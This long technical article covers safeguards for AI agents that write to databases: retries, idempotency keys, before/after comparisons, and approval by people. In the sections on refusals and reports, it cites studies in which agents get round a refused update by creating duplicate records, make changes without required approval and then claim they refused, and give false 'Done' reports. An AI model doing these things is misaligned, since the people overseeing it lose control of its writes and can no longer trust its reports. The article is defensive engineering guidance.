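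Refusing a write can also be riskier than allowing it. Suppose A-204 is mistakenly priced at 14 cents, and the agent proposes the correct 1250. The change is so large that a comparison with the old value flags it. If the shop would lose €500 before anyone looked at the flag, L_b is €500 and the threshold rises to 500/700, so the handler should allow the correction unless it is more than 71% likely to be wrong. Better still, the handler could take the item off sale, which limits the loss whichever price is right.

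A hospital may prefer recording an unconfirmed allergy with a clear label to leaving the field empty while somebody checks. In such cases a warning is better than blocking the write, if the person who sees the warning reads it and knows the facts.

### The trader who overrode the warnings

People don't always read warnings, as a mistake at Citigroup in London showed. Two UK regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority, fined the bank a total of £61.6 million for the mistake and related failings. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) gives the details.

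On 2 May 2022, a trader wanted to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million. The order screen had one field for the basket's value and another for the number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the units field, a misfielded value like a price entered in the field for quantity in stock. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the order came to $444 billion across 349 stocks.

The order then met several controls:

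| Control | What happened |
|---|---|
| A field showing the basket's value | The data feed was down, so the software used a price of −1 and showed −58,000,000 |
| A warning for baskets above $100 million | It had no market data and showed no amount, and the trader overrode it |
| Warnings about single stocks | The trader overrode them all |
| Hard blocks on single stocks | They stopped 58 orders worth $248 billion |
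| A final confirmation showing about $196 billion | The trader clicked "OK" |

The warnings and hard blocks appeared in one list of 711 messages, and only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. According to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024), 65 of the messages were hard blocks, which a trader can't override. Later controls suspended many of the remaining orders, and the trader noticed and cancelled the rest about 14 minutes after placing the order. By then the bank had sold $1.4 billion of shares, and it lost $48 million.

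Citigroup's New York desk had a $4 billion hard block on the total value of a basket, but its London desk didn't. The FCA concluded that this block would have cancelled the entire order, and the bank added it in London 11 days after the order.

This is one incident, chosen because the warnings failed. Regulators don't write notices about orders that traders correct after reading a warning. The details are still useful for designing a handler. The missing price feed disabled the warning about the basket's size and made the wrong order look right, so an outage and an error did coincide. The hard blocks stopped some of the stocks and let the others continue, although all of them came from the same mistake. So if an agent reprices 400 items and 60 of the new prices fail a check for unit confusion, the handler should hold all 400.

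A developer can also accidentally recreate the trader's override button by giving `update_item` an argument such as `ignore_warnings`, which the model can set to true to proceed with the write. The override should be available only to a person, outside the agent's tools.

### Reread, recalculate, check again

After a refusal, what the software should do next depends on the reason:

| Reason for the refusal | What the handler should do |
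|---|---|
| The record changed after the agent read it | Start again from a fresh read |
| The value breaks a hard rule, such as a negative stock | Return the error and don't repeat the same call |
| The value is suspicious but possible | Hold the write for a person |
| The unit or a required fact is missing | Ask for it |
| The database didn't reply | Find out whether the write happened |

When the guard refuses a write because the record has changed, the agent can easily retry in the wrong way, although this looks like the easiest of these cases to handle. In the stock example, the guard refuses the agent's write of 35 because another worker's sale has moved the record from version 17 to version 18.

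| Step | Faulty retry | Correct retry |
|---|---|---|
| Reread the item | Takes only the new version, 18 | Takes the new stock, 30, and version 18 |
| Recalculate | Keeps 35 | 30 − 5 = 25 |
| Write | 35, expecting version 18 | 25, expecting version 18 |
| Result of the guard | Passes | Passes |
| Stock in the database | 35, ten too many | 25, correct |

In the faulty retry, the shop loses the other worker's update even though the version guard works as designed, because the value and the version come from different reads.

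A relative write avoids the problem for a simple deduction. When the calculation is too complicated for one SQL statement, ordinary software can repeat the whole sequence:

```python
for attempt in range(3):
    item = get_item("A-204")
    new_stock = item["stock"] - 5
    if new_stock < 0:
        return escalate("Not enough stock.")
    if guarded_write("A-204", new_stock, item["version"]):
        return "Done."
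return escalate("A-204 keeps changing.")
```

The new stock always comes from the same read as the version. After three failures, the handler *escalates*, meaning it passes the case to a person and changes nothing.

If the model has to do the recalculation, each attempt takes longer and is more likely to fail. With six changes an hour, a 30-second attempt fails 4.9% of the time, and three in a row fail in about one case in 9,000. With 10-minute attempts, three in a row fail 25% of the time. A quarter of such tasks would then go to a person, which suggests redesigning the task rather than raising the retry limit.

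The handler must repeat every check on each attempt, not only the version comparison. *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) tested this with scripted payments and other operations in which an agent's permission had changed before the last step, for example through revocation. Software that relied on the original permission rejected none of 112 such operations, while software that checked again rejected all 112. The software that rechecked also completed all 16 recoveries with valid permission and all 16 in which it first had to refresh outdated information. The tests show that the mechanism works, but they didn't measure how often a business would need it.

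Agents handle refusals badly. In the business workflows of *One Success Isn't Reliability*, an average of 79.9% of failed runs fell mainly into a category that covers poor recovery from tool errors, failed preconditions and unsuccessful searches. Some agents carried on as if the action had succeeded.

### What to tell the agent

The wording of a refusal affects what the agent does next. Zheng and colleagues tested this with four small open models. In each case, a guard had blocked an action that a change had made unsafe, and no retry could be safe. They gave each agent one of four notices and counted how often it tried again. The right-hand column below leaves out Llama-3.2-3B, which behaved very differently from the other three.

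| Content of the notice | All four models | Llama-3.2-3B | The other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| The version changed, plus a read from a replica | 48.2% | 96.5% | 31% |
| The version changed, plus the true current state | 26.6% | 86.7% | 5% |
| A precondition failed, plus the true current state | 5.2% | 13.3% | 2% |
| Which precondition failed, and the value found | 1.6% | 4.6% | 0.5% |

An agent that received the top notice could see the old state in the replica and reasonably conclude that its action was still fine. For three of the models, supplying the true state was enough to prevent most retries. Llama-3.2-3B kept retrying until it received a notice that a precondition had failed. Naming the precondition reduced retries by a further 3.6 percentage points, less than the five points Zheng and colleagues had set in advance as the smallest meaningful difference.

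For the shop, a good notice might be "No change made. The stock of A-204 is now 30, not 40, so 35 is out of date." The handler has just read the current value, so it can include it without another read.

A stronger model would presumably need less help than these four. The test also had no cases in which retrying was right, so a model that always gave up would have scored perfectly. After most conflicts over stock, the agent should try again with a new number, and the experiment didn't test which notice best encourages that. Even with a better notice, the guard is still needed to block the remaining retries.

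Very small models may even become more likely to repeat a call after seeing it fail. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, tested six models with between 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters. Among a fixed set of possible next calls, the probability of repeating the failed one rose from 0.06 to 0.54 once the failure was in the context. The text of the failed call accounted for 83% of the effect, and the notice that it had failed mattered little. Few businesses would let a model this small change prices, but a developer using one could try removing the failed call from the context and leaving only the notice.

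### Creating a record instead of updating one

An agent may also get around a refusal by creating a new record. In EntCollabBench, Yu, Wang and colleagues found that when an update or a search failed, agents sometimes created a new incident or help article instead. They describe this as a failure that occurs across models.

In the shop, an agent that can't update A-204 might call `create_item` to add the same product again at 1350. The old record stays at 1250, so customers see two prices, and later sales may reduce either record's stock. A version guard can't prevent this, because a new record has no earlier version. The new record also passes the range and type checks.

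If the product has an identifier from outside the shop, such as a barcode, a uniqueness constraint on that field makes the database reject the duplicate. The agent could still leave the barcode out or invent one, so the field should be compulsory and the handler should check it against the supplier's list. A simpler precaution is to withhold `create_item` from any agent whose task is to update existing items. This doesn't work for the cleaning company at the beginning, because its agent has to decide whether a form belongs to an old job or a new one. There, the handler could hold any new record that follows a failed update in the same session.

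### When nobody knows whether the write happened

Sometimes the handler sends a write and receives no reply. The database may never have received the request, it may have committed the change before the connection failed, or the request may still be on its way. A handler that fails closed therefore can't report that nothing changed.

Simply repeating a relative write could deduct the 5 units twice. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, put a layer of software between the agent and its tools that looks before it retries. After an unclear result it waits briefly and reads the current state:

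- If the intended change is there, it reports success.
- If the change is missing, it sends the request again.
- If it can't tell, it waits and looks again, up to a limit.

The tests used Gemini Flash-Lite, a small commercial model, on two simulated tasks. One was to activate a customer and send a single welcome message, and the other was to record an invoice. At the highest fault rate, the share of runs with a duplicate fell from 72% to 20% on the customer task and from 76% to 20% on the invoice task.

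The comparison is biased in the method's favor because Mansoor and colleagues told the ordinary agent to retry without checking. Each group also had only 25 runs. In a separate test, a version that checked but never retried did about as well as the full method, producing duplicates in 20% of runs compared with the full method's 28%. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from checking.

Checking the stock before retrying can't prevent a double deduction if the original request is still on its way. Suppose the handler sends a request to deduct 5 from a stock of 40, receives no reply, and then reads the stock, which is still 40. It treats the request as failed and sends it again, which reduces the stock to 35. Then the original request arrives, and the stock falls to 30.

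Li (2026) proves in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* that no amount of checking can distinguish a lost request from a slow one unless the service guarantees a maximum delay. Until the slow request arrives, the database looks the same as if the request had been lost. A handler that eventually retries lost requests will therefore also retry slow ones.

Li measured the consequences in 25,930 runs on simulated services for billing, email, support tickets and similar work. The main test of leading models included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and the instructions asked for each action to happen exactly once.

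| What happened to the request | Runs with a duplicate, leading models |
|---|---|
| The service carried it out, but the reply was lost | 0.5% |
| The service carried it out 90 seconds later | 56% |
| The network delivered it twice | 74% |

Strong models evidently tend to check the service before retrying a request. For late requests, GPT-6 Astra did best, with duplicates in 25% of runs, compared with 68% for Claude Opus 5.5. Agents caused fewer duplicates when a service gave them no way to check. In those cases they usually asked a person, while agents that could check relied on what they found.

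Waiting longer works if the delay is short and known. When every late request took 90 seconds, software that waited 120 seconds before checking got 99% of runs right. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, software that waited an hour got only 84% right and took 50 minutes per run on average.

The better solution is an *idempotency key*, an identifier that stays the same each time the handler sends a particular request. The service carries out the request for each key at most once. When Li made keys available for every write in the simulation, agents almost always used them, and duplicates fell from 28% of runs to 4%. None of the 432 retries that reused the original key produced a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from agents that had left the key out of the first request or made up a new one for the retry.

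In the shop, the handler can save the key in the same transaction as the change:

```sql
BEGIN;
INSERT INTO operations (operation_id) VALUES ('sale-8841');
UPDATE items
SET stock = stock - 5, version = version + 1
WHERE item_id = 'A-204';
COMMIT;
```

The `operations` table accepts each identifier only once. If the database has already committed `sale-8841`, the `INSERT` fails and the stock doesn't change. If another attempt is in progress, the `INSERT` waits for it to finish. He and Yu use the same arrangement, but their software also rejects a request that reuses an identifier with different contents.

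When two attempts use the same key, one must wait for the other to finish. *Scoring Recovery-Time Agent Security* (2026) describes a service that looks up a key when a request arrives but doesn't reserve it. After a slow request passes this check, a retry with the same key overtakes it and commits. The slow request then commits without checking again, so the service makes the change twice. A developer who depends on somebody else's service should test how it handles two simultaneous requests with the same key.

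The model shouldn't choose the key, for the same reason that it shouldn't supply the version number. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) showed models a valid key that they were told was safe to retry with, and another key that gave no protection. When the useless key was labelled "Candidate recovery key", GPT-5.6 Luna retried with the valid key in only 10 of 40 cases and with the useless one in 11. When the label was "Alternative key string", it used the valid key in 39. GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra chose correctly every time. The test covered four software tasks with reasoning switched off, but the handler can remove even this small risk by storing the key and supplying it on each retry.

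It should also create one key for each instruction rather than deriving the key from the contents of the request. Mansoor and colleagues compute the key from the agent, the action, its contents and the approximate time. If one agent recorded two real sales of 5 units within the same period, both would get the same key, and the database would deduct only one.

Keys also prevent an error that the correct retry sequence would otherwise cause. Suppose the agent's write of 35 succeeds but the reply gets lost, and the handler sends the write again with version 17. The guard refuses it because the record is now at version 18. The agent then follows the rule for a changed record. It rereads the stock, finds 35, subtracts 5 again and writes 30, even though the record changed only because of its own first write. The handler must therefore look up the key before it treats a refusal as a conflict with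 another writer.

Ordinary software sometimes retries a write without telling the agent. In Li's tests, automatic retries like those in many programming libraries reduced the share of fully correct runs from 72% to 50%. Developers should turn off automatic retries for any write that has no key.

The agent's report can't replace any of this. In 90% of the runs with duplicates in Li's main test, the agent said it had completed the task.

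### Approval by a person

When the handler can't resolve a case, it has to ask somebody. If a reviewer catches a share r of the wrong writes and each review costs c, reviewing is better than letting the write through when

p × r × L_w > c

If 4% of the writes in the queue are wrong, a wrong write costs €200 and a review costs €2, reviewing every write saves the shop money if the reviewer catches more than a quarter of the errors. Even that may be hard, because the reviewer has to stay alert through about 24 correct writes for every wrong one.

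Evidence suggests that people often review agents' actions poorly. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents that work on a user's files. Weak review by the user contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had set the software to approve every action automatically, often to avoid hundreds of approval requests in a session. In 31, the request showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping the review under time pressure.

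Both works concern software and files, and reports of problems leave out the reviews that went well. A bookkeeper may well check invoices more carefully than a programmer checks commands, but it would be unwise to assume a high r without measuring it. The shop could measure it by putting a few deliberately wrong prices in the queue and counting how many the reviewer catches.

Sending fewer, clearer requests should help. The screen should show the instruction, the stock the agent read, the calculation, and the current stock together, so the manager can see at once that 35 is wrong.

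Even a careful approval can go out of date. At the earlier rate of six changes an hour, a record has a 95% chance of changing during the 30 minutes the manager takes to reply, so the handler shouldn't write 35 just because she approved it. But a version guard would make the handler refuse nearly every write she had approved, and she would soon stop reading the requests.

*Faramesh* (2026), a system for controlling agents' actions, treats a person's approval as one input to the decision. After a person approves an action, the software evaluates it again against the current state before deciding whether to run it. Requests can also expire if nobody answers. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that asking for approval too often tires people into granting blanket approval, while asking too seldom leaves old permissions in force.

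For many writes, the shop can avoid the dilemma by asking the manager to approve the change and its conditions instead of the final number. She would approve "deduct 5 units if at least 5 remain", and the handler would run this as a relative write with a predicate guard. Other sales during the half hour would not make the stock count wrong. For a price, she would approve "raise the price from 1250 to 1350", and the handler would ask her again only if the price was no longer 1250. If she doesn't answer by the deadline, the price stays as it is.

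## Comparing the database before and after the write

An agent can change hundreds of records with a single statement, more than a person can easily check by reading. Software can instead compare the database before and after the write and check whether the changes match the request. The *before image* is the contents of the affected records before the write, and the *after image* is their contents afterwards.

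### The steps of the comparison

1. Save the before image.
2. Make the change in an open transaction or in a separate copy of the database.
3. Compute the difference between the before image and the after image.
4. Test the difference against what the user asked for.
5. If every test passes, commit. Otherwise, roll back the transaction or discard the copy.

For the third step, *Agent-Diff* uses these definitions for each table T:

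Inserts = T_after \ T_before

Deletes = T_before \ T_after

Updates = {(e, e′) : e.pk = e′.pk and e ≠ e′}

The backslash keeps the rows on its left that are missing on its right, and pk is the *primary key*, the field that identifies a row, such as an order number. An updated row keeps its key but has different contents, so software should find inserts and deletes by comparing only the keys. If it compares whole rows, it will also count each updated row as a deletion and an insertion.

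Other people can change the database while the comparison runs. By default, each statement in PostgreSQL reads whatever others have just committed, so a colleague's correction could appear in the difference and make a good write fail. The handler can avoid this by opening the transaction at the *repeatable read* level, where every statement reads the data as it stood at one moment. If the agent then tries to update a row that someone else has since changed, PostgreSQL cancels the transaction and the handler starts again. EffectMatch, a system described in *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), locks the tables instead, which makes other writers wait.

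The agent must not be able to end the transaction itself. If the handler runs whatever SQL the model writes, the model can include a `COMMIT`, which makes the changes permanent before the test runs. MySQL and MariaDB also commit the open transaction before they run a statement that changes a table's structure. When Kaya and colleagues dropped a table inside a transaction and rolled back, the table returned on PostgreSQL and SQLite but not on MySQL and MariaDB.

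### A 10% rise for one country's orders

Kaya and colleagues gave their agents a task in which prices had gone up for Turkish customers, and the agent had to raise the totals of those customers' orders by 10%. Suppose the shop has five orders:

| Order | Country | Total before, in cents | Correct total after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 501 | Turkey | 2000 | 2200 |
| 502 | Germany | 3500 | 3500 |
| 503 | Turkey | 1200 | 1320 |
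| 504 | Germany | 900 | 900 |
| 505 | France | 5000 | 5000 |
| Sum | | 12600 | 12920 |

The handler can save the before image, run the agent's update, and look for wrong totals:

```sql
BEGIN ISOLATION LEVEL REPEATABLE READ;
CREATE TEMP TABLE before_image ON COMMIT DROP AS
SELECT * FROM orders;

-- The agent's update runs here.

SELECT order_id, b.total_cents AS old_total, a.total_cents AS new_total
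FROM before_image b FULL JOIN orders a USING (order_id)
WHERE a.total_cents IS DISTINCT FROM
  CASE WHEN b.country = 'TR' THEN round(b.total_cents * 1.10)
       ELSE b.total_cents END;
```

The query lists every order whose new total isn't the expected one, including orders that the agent deleted or added. If the list is empty, the totals are as expected. The handler can run three simpler tests alongside it:

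- The number of changed orders must be two.
- No field except the total may change.
- The sum of all orders must rise by exactly 320 cents, which is 10% of the Turkish orders.

Each of these tests catches some mistakes and misses others:

| What the agent did | Orders changed | Sum of all orders | Tests that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out the country | 5 | 13860 | Number of orders, sum, each total |
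| Raised the German orders | 2 | 13040 | Sum, each total |
| Raised the Turkish orders twice | 2 | 13272 | Sum, each total |
| Added each Turkish order's increase to the other | 2 | 12920 | Each total |
| Raised the right orders and also marked 501 as shipped | 2 | 12920 | Unchanged fields |

The earlier test, which compares a single value with its old one, would miss all five mistakes because no total rises by more than 21%.

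Counting rows is the weakest of these tests. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026) compared the number of writes to each table in AppWorld, a set of simulated apps for testing agents, with the number in a correct run. This detects repeated writes, but it doesn't compare values, so the paper classes the 33 runs with matching counts as unconfirmed.

The weaker tests are still useful when software can't calculate the expected values. Suppose an agent reads a supplier's letter and updates forty purchase prices. The handler may have no formula for the new prices, but it can require that only the purchase prices of this supplier's items change. If the agent moves stock between two warehouses, the handler can require that the total stock stays the same.

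### Changes that the request didn't mention

A comparison finds changes only in the tables it covers. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an agent that marks invoice 4711 as paid. The update succeeds, but a database trigger also adds a notification that nobody approved, and someone who checks only the invoice will miss it.

EffectMatch therefore watches a registered group of tables, including ones that the request doesn't mention. It records every write to them, whether the agent's statement or a trigger made it. Some triggers wait until the commit, so EffectMatch makes them run early, while it can still roll the transaction back. Let A be the list of approved changes and E the list of observed ones. EffectMatch commits only if

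E = A

and it can also establish that E is complete. If it can't, because a write might have gone somewhere it doesn't watch, it makes no change.

Tests of EffectMatch on three PostgreSQL tasks used triggers to cause an extra write, a missing row or an altered value. Running the SQL directly committed all 27 faulty results. A rule that inspected only the SQL statement also committed them all, because the statement itself was correct. EffectMatch rejected all 27 and committed all nine correct results. On twelve tasks from simulated shopping, customer support and travel, it rejected all 117 faulty results and blocked no correct ones.

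On those twelve tasks, the researchers also tried the common practice of discarding the work whenever a tool reports an error. When they made the agent's calls repeat, nine runs ended in a wrong state and 27 in the right one, because repeating some calls does no harm. Discarding on errors let all nine wrong results through and blocked twelve of the right ones. EffectMatch, which checks the final state of the data, judged all 36 runs correctly.

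### Where the expected values come from

These perfect scores depend on a perfect list of approved changes. For the three database tasks and the twelve business tasks, the researchers worked out the list themselves from the request, the initial data and the business rules. In a larger test of 206 tasks, they used the saved result of a correct run, which a business doesn't have for a change it hasn't made yet.

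Building the list from the agent's own tool call can make the check miss a wrong value. Suppose the manager asks for a 10% rise on Turkish orders, and the agent calls the tool with the country code TM, for Turkmenistan, instead of TR. If the handler reads the country from the call, it checks for changes to orders from Turkmenistan, finds exactly those, and commits. Zhang and colleagues call this self-attestation and require the expected result to come from the user or the application.

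Even an independent list can contain the same mistake as the agent's update. If order 503 has the wrong country in the database, both the update and the test will use that country, and the test will pass. The comparison can prove only that the database changed as expected, so somebody still has to check that the expectation was right.

If the manager enters "TR" and "10%" in a form, ordinary software can calculate every expected total, but it could also make the change without an agent. The full comparison is therefore easiest to build for the tasks where it adds the least. It is more useful for work that needs some judgment, such as reading the supplier's letter. Nobody can list the new values in advance for that kind of work, but it is easy to say what must stay the same.

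### Preview, test and read-back

Software can look at the effect of a write at different moments:

| | When it happens | What happens if it reveals an error | What can make it misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preview | Before the write | The handler doesn't make the write | The records change before the real write |
| Test inside the transaction | After the write but before the commit | The handler rolls back | Wrong expected values, or tables that the test leaves out |
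| Read-back | After the commit | Somebody has to repair the record | An outdated copy, a shortened result, or a later change |

A person can judge a preview such as "Two orders, total increase €3.20" much more easily than an SQL statement. But a new Turkish order may arrive while the manager is deciding, so a commit guard should refuse the write if the affected records no longer match the preview.

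The best place for an automatic test is inside the transaction, because the test checks the same rows that the database is about to commit, and no other user has seen them yet.

When a remote service makes the change, the agent can often check it only by reading the value back afterward. This confirms that the service stored the value, but not that the value is right. An agent that writes a wrong price of 13500 will read back 13500, and by then customers may have seen it.

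Reading back from a lagging replica can lead the agent to repeat a successful write. Suppose the agent deducts 5 units from a stock of 40, and the main database correctly stores 35. The agent then reads from a replica that still contains 40, concludes that the write failed, and deducts 5 again, which leaves the stock at 30. The handler should read from the main database, or wait until the replica has caught up with the write.

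The result an agent receives can also be incomplete. *No Trace, No Claim* (2026) describes an agent running on a small Qwen model that received the first 100 of 343 rows. The result included the full count and was marked incomplete, but the model still reported 100 as the total. An agent that counts its own changes could make the same mistake, so the handler should have the database count them.

Finally, a correct read-back can soon go out of date. In *Incident-Arena* (2026), researchers gave an agent a database fault to repair while an outside process reintroduced the fault about once a second. In 11 of 17 runs, the agent reported the fault as resolved, each time after a test write had succeeded before the fault returned. Without the outside process, the agent repaired the fault and reported it correctly in all 17 runs. The test was deliberately unfair, but a shop can have the same problem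 more slowly if a nightly import from an old system overwrites each corrected price.

### Holding back a whole task

Many tasks change more than the database. An agent might change a price in the database, edit a price list in a file, and email the new price to customers. If the price is wrong, rolling back the database transaction doesn't undo the file edit or the email. Two research systems, Cordon and Atomix, extend the idea of a transaction to the whole task.

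*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) places software between the agent and its tools. Changes that the software can undo go into a *shadow state*, a private version that only the agent can read. Emails and other outward actions wait in an *outbox*. When the agent has finished, Cordon examines the whole task, including which earlier results led to each action. If the task passes, Cordon applies the private changes and releases the outbox. Otherwise it discards both.

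The shadow state in Cordon's prototype covers files, not database rows, so a team would have to combine the design with open transactions or copies of its database. Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 tasks that each contained a risky action. Without protection, the agent completed all 45 risky actions. Simplified versions of existing defences stopped 14 in time, and Cordon stopped all 45. The risky actions were leaking secrets, changing sensitive settings and mass deletion, so the result shows little about wrong values. When every risky action needed approval, the average task took 31 seconds instead of 26.

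In 15 scripted trials, Cordon's undo took a median of 4 milliseconds, left no differences, and let the work continue every time. Git's restore command left a median of 73 differences because it ignores untracked files.

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) treats each action according to whether it is reversible. A database write takes effect at once. If the task later fails, Atomix runs a *compensation*, an action that cancels the earlier one, such as setting the price back to 1250. An email or bank transfer waits until the task commits. Atomix also delays the commit until no earlier task can still change the records involved.

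To test the email rule, the researchers ran 500 trials in which the task failed or became invalid, so that no email should have gone out:

| Method | Emails sent by mistake |
|---|---|
| Every action takes effect at once | 500 |
| Compensation after a failure | 400 |
| Return to a saved state and try again | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix, with email wrongly classed as reversible | 300 |

All the methods delivered the 500 intended emails. Two older methods also made no mistakes, but each needed more code to connect to the email tool. The bottom row matters most to a developer because Atomix depends on someone classifying each tool correctly.

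For a shop, the weak point of Atomix is the database write, because customers can see a wrong price of 13500 until the compensation runs. An open transaction is safer because nobody outside it sees the new value before the commit. Neither approach detects that 13500 is wrong, but Atomix lets the developer attach a test just before the commit, and that test could compare the new value with the before image.

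### Working in a branch

A transaction left open overnight can hold locks and block other writers. Making the change on a *branch* instead avoids this. *BranchBench* (2026) defines a branch as a named, isolated state of the database that starts from a parent state and can change independently. The database stores only the differences where it can, so making a branch doesn't require copying every row.

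The agent works in the branch, software compares the branch with the original, and a manager can take a day to review the result. *Git4Data* (2026) builds this into a database, with commands to save a snapshot, create a branch, list the differences and merge. *Introducing Consort* (2026) uses branches to test software that an agent has written. Each test runs on a fresh branch of real data, which the system then discards, so one test's writes can't affect the next.

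Other people can keep changing the main database before a merge, so the merge can overwrite their changes. It needs the same commit guard as any other delayed write.

Agents already use branches heavily. *Supporting Our AI Overlords* (2025) reports that agents on Neon, a hosted PostgreSQL service, created 20 times as many branches as people did and rolled back 50 times as often. Current systems can struggle with heavy branching. *Agentic Data Environments* (2026) describes an experiment in which an agent explored alternatives in a 1,000-step search. Neon completed 3% of the steps because it limits how many branches can exist at once, and DoltgreSQL, a competitor, completed 17% in two hours. A shop that makes one branch for each large price change would create far too few branches to reach these limits.

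### Effects that nobody can roll back

A database can roll back a change because it controls every copy of the data involved. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) defines an effect as reversible if the software can restore the earlier state from a recent snapshot without help from anyone else. By this definition, sending an email and deleting a file from someone else's server are both irreversible.

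Undoing an action outside the database requires another action, its inverse, that restores the earlier state. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) points out that some actions have no inverse, and proposes that developers identify these in advance and require explicit permission for them. Even when an inverse exists, some effects of the original action may remain. *UndoBench* (2026), a benchmark of recovery from failures, classes an international bank transfer as an action that a later one can compensate for, but a customer who gets the money back has still been without it for some days and may have paid a fee. For payments and messages, *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) therefore considers compensation weaker than prevention.

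Compensation can also damage correct data. Suppose an agent deducts 5 units from a stock of 40 for a sale that never took place, and the shop then sells 3, which leaves 32. Restoring the before image would return the stock to 40 and erase the real sale from the count. Adding 5 gives the correct figure, 37. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) makes the general point that undoing one agent's work mustn't undo another's. It proposes labelling every action with its task's identifier, so that software can find and reverse only that task's writes.

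For the email about a new price, the shop can keep the outbox in its own database:

```sql
BEGIN;
UPDATE items
SET unit_price_cents = 1350, version = version + 1
WHERE item_id = 'A-204';
INSERT INTO outbox (message) VALUES ('A-204 now costs EUR 13.50');
-- The handler compares the before and after images here.
COMMIT;
```

A separate program reads only committed messages from the outbox and sends them. If the comparison fails, the rollback removes both the price and the message.

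This works less well when one task has several irreversible effects. If the program sends the email and the bank then refuses a transfer, the task is half done. Mohammadi and colleagues accept that no software above the tools can prevent this. Atomix retries, and if that fails, it records which effects happened and which didn't.

### What agents changed and what they reported

Kaya and colleagues compared database states before and after the write in a November 2026 study of what happens when an agent makes a mistake in a database. They build LibreDB Studio, a database tool, and sell a related product. They disclosed this and didn't test their own agent.

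In one study, researchers filled each database with records for a made-up shop and marked every fiftieth record as protected. After each trial, software compared the database with its state before the trial and counted the protected records that had disappeared or changed without reason. The score did not depend on the agent's account of what it had done. To test the comparison, the researchers deliberately damaged each type of database and confirmed that the software detected the damage.

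In one task, the agent had to repair a failing revenue report, and in 19 of 612 trials it deleted ordinary orders to do so. The main score recorded no loss because none of these orders was protected. A comparison that samples one record in fifty can miss a small error, so a shop should compare every record that a write could change.

In one part of the study, scripts carried out 22 typical mistakes on PostgreSQL, MySQL, MariaDB and SQLite, with no model involved. The researchers tried two standard precautions, one of which was *least privilege*, which gives the agent's account only the permissions its work requires. It prevented all 12 losses from dropped tables and similar objects, but none of the six from mass updates, where a mistake changed every row, because an account that may change orders, for example, can change all of them. SQLite has no user accounts, so this precaution doesn't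 apply to it.

A list of forbidden statements blocked all six mass updates, for example by refusing any `UPDATE` without a `WHERE` clause. But the researchers wrote the list and the mistakes in the same week. An update that names the wrong country also includes a `WHERE` clause, so such a rule would not block it.

The other precaution was the minimum backup that each database's documentation describes. It undid every loss of protected records:

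| Mistakes that caused permanent loss | PostgreSQL | MySQL | MariaDB | SQLite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without a backup | 17 of 21 | 18 of 21 | 18 of 21 | 15 of 17 |
| With the minimum backup | None | None | None | None |

The result confirms that the documented instructions work, but the conditions were ideal. The researchers took each backup just before the mistake, and nobody made a legitimate change in between. If a shop discovers a wrong price rise after a week, restoring the whole database to its state before the rise would also discard a week of correct sales. With a saved before image, the shop can work out which orders to repair and leave the rest alone.

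In the other part of the study, agents running on six small open models worked on nine kinds of database. The agent caused damage in 739 trials with the four main models. In at least 149 of these, or 20%, it left no usable account of what it had done. In 123 of the 739 trials, the agent wrote no report, almost always because it had used up its 15 turns. Of the 616 reports that agents did write, at least 26, or 4%, missed the damage or denied it.

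Kaya and colleagues produced these counts after seeing the main results. Their original measure gave 23%, but it relied on matching words, and 23 of the 49 reports it had marked as wrong turned out to be accurate when they read them. They didn't reread the reports that had passed, so the true figures may be higher. However, larger models with more turns would probably finish their reports more often.

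A missing report is easy to replace, because the handler can write one from the difference between the two states: "Orders 501 and 503 changed, total increase €3.20." A false report is more dangerous, because it gives people a reason not to check the database. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), 69% of the unfaithful claims by programming agents overstated what the agent had achieved. One agent reported "Done" after it had sent its changes to the wrong copy of a project.

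The comparison is necessary even with larger models. Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, tested nine models in a simulated company and measured damage by checking the state of the database. In one task, the agent should have stopped and waited for a board to approve a change. Every model family made the change without approval at least once, and Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 5 of 32 runs. Agents from one family made the change and then said they had refused. Anyone who graded those runs by reading the conversation would have called them safe.

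Khurdi also found that no task went wrong in every run. A single trial of the approval task would have missed Claude Opus 4.6's error 84% of the time, so an agent passing one test before it starts work is weak evidence that its later writes will be correct.
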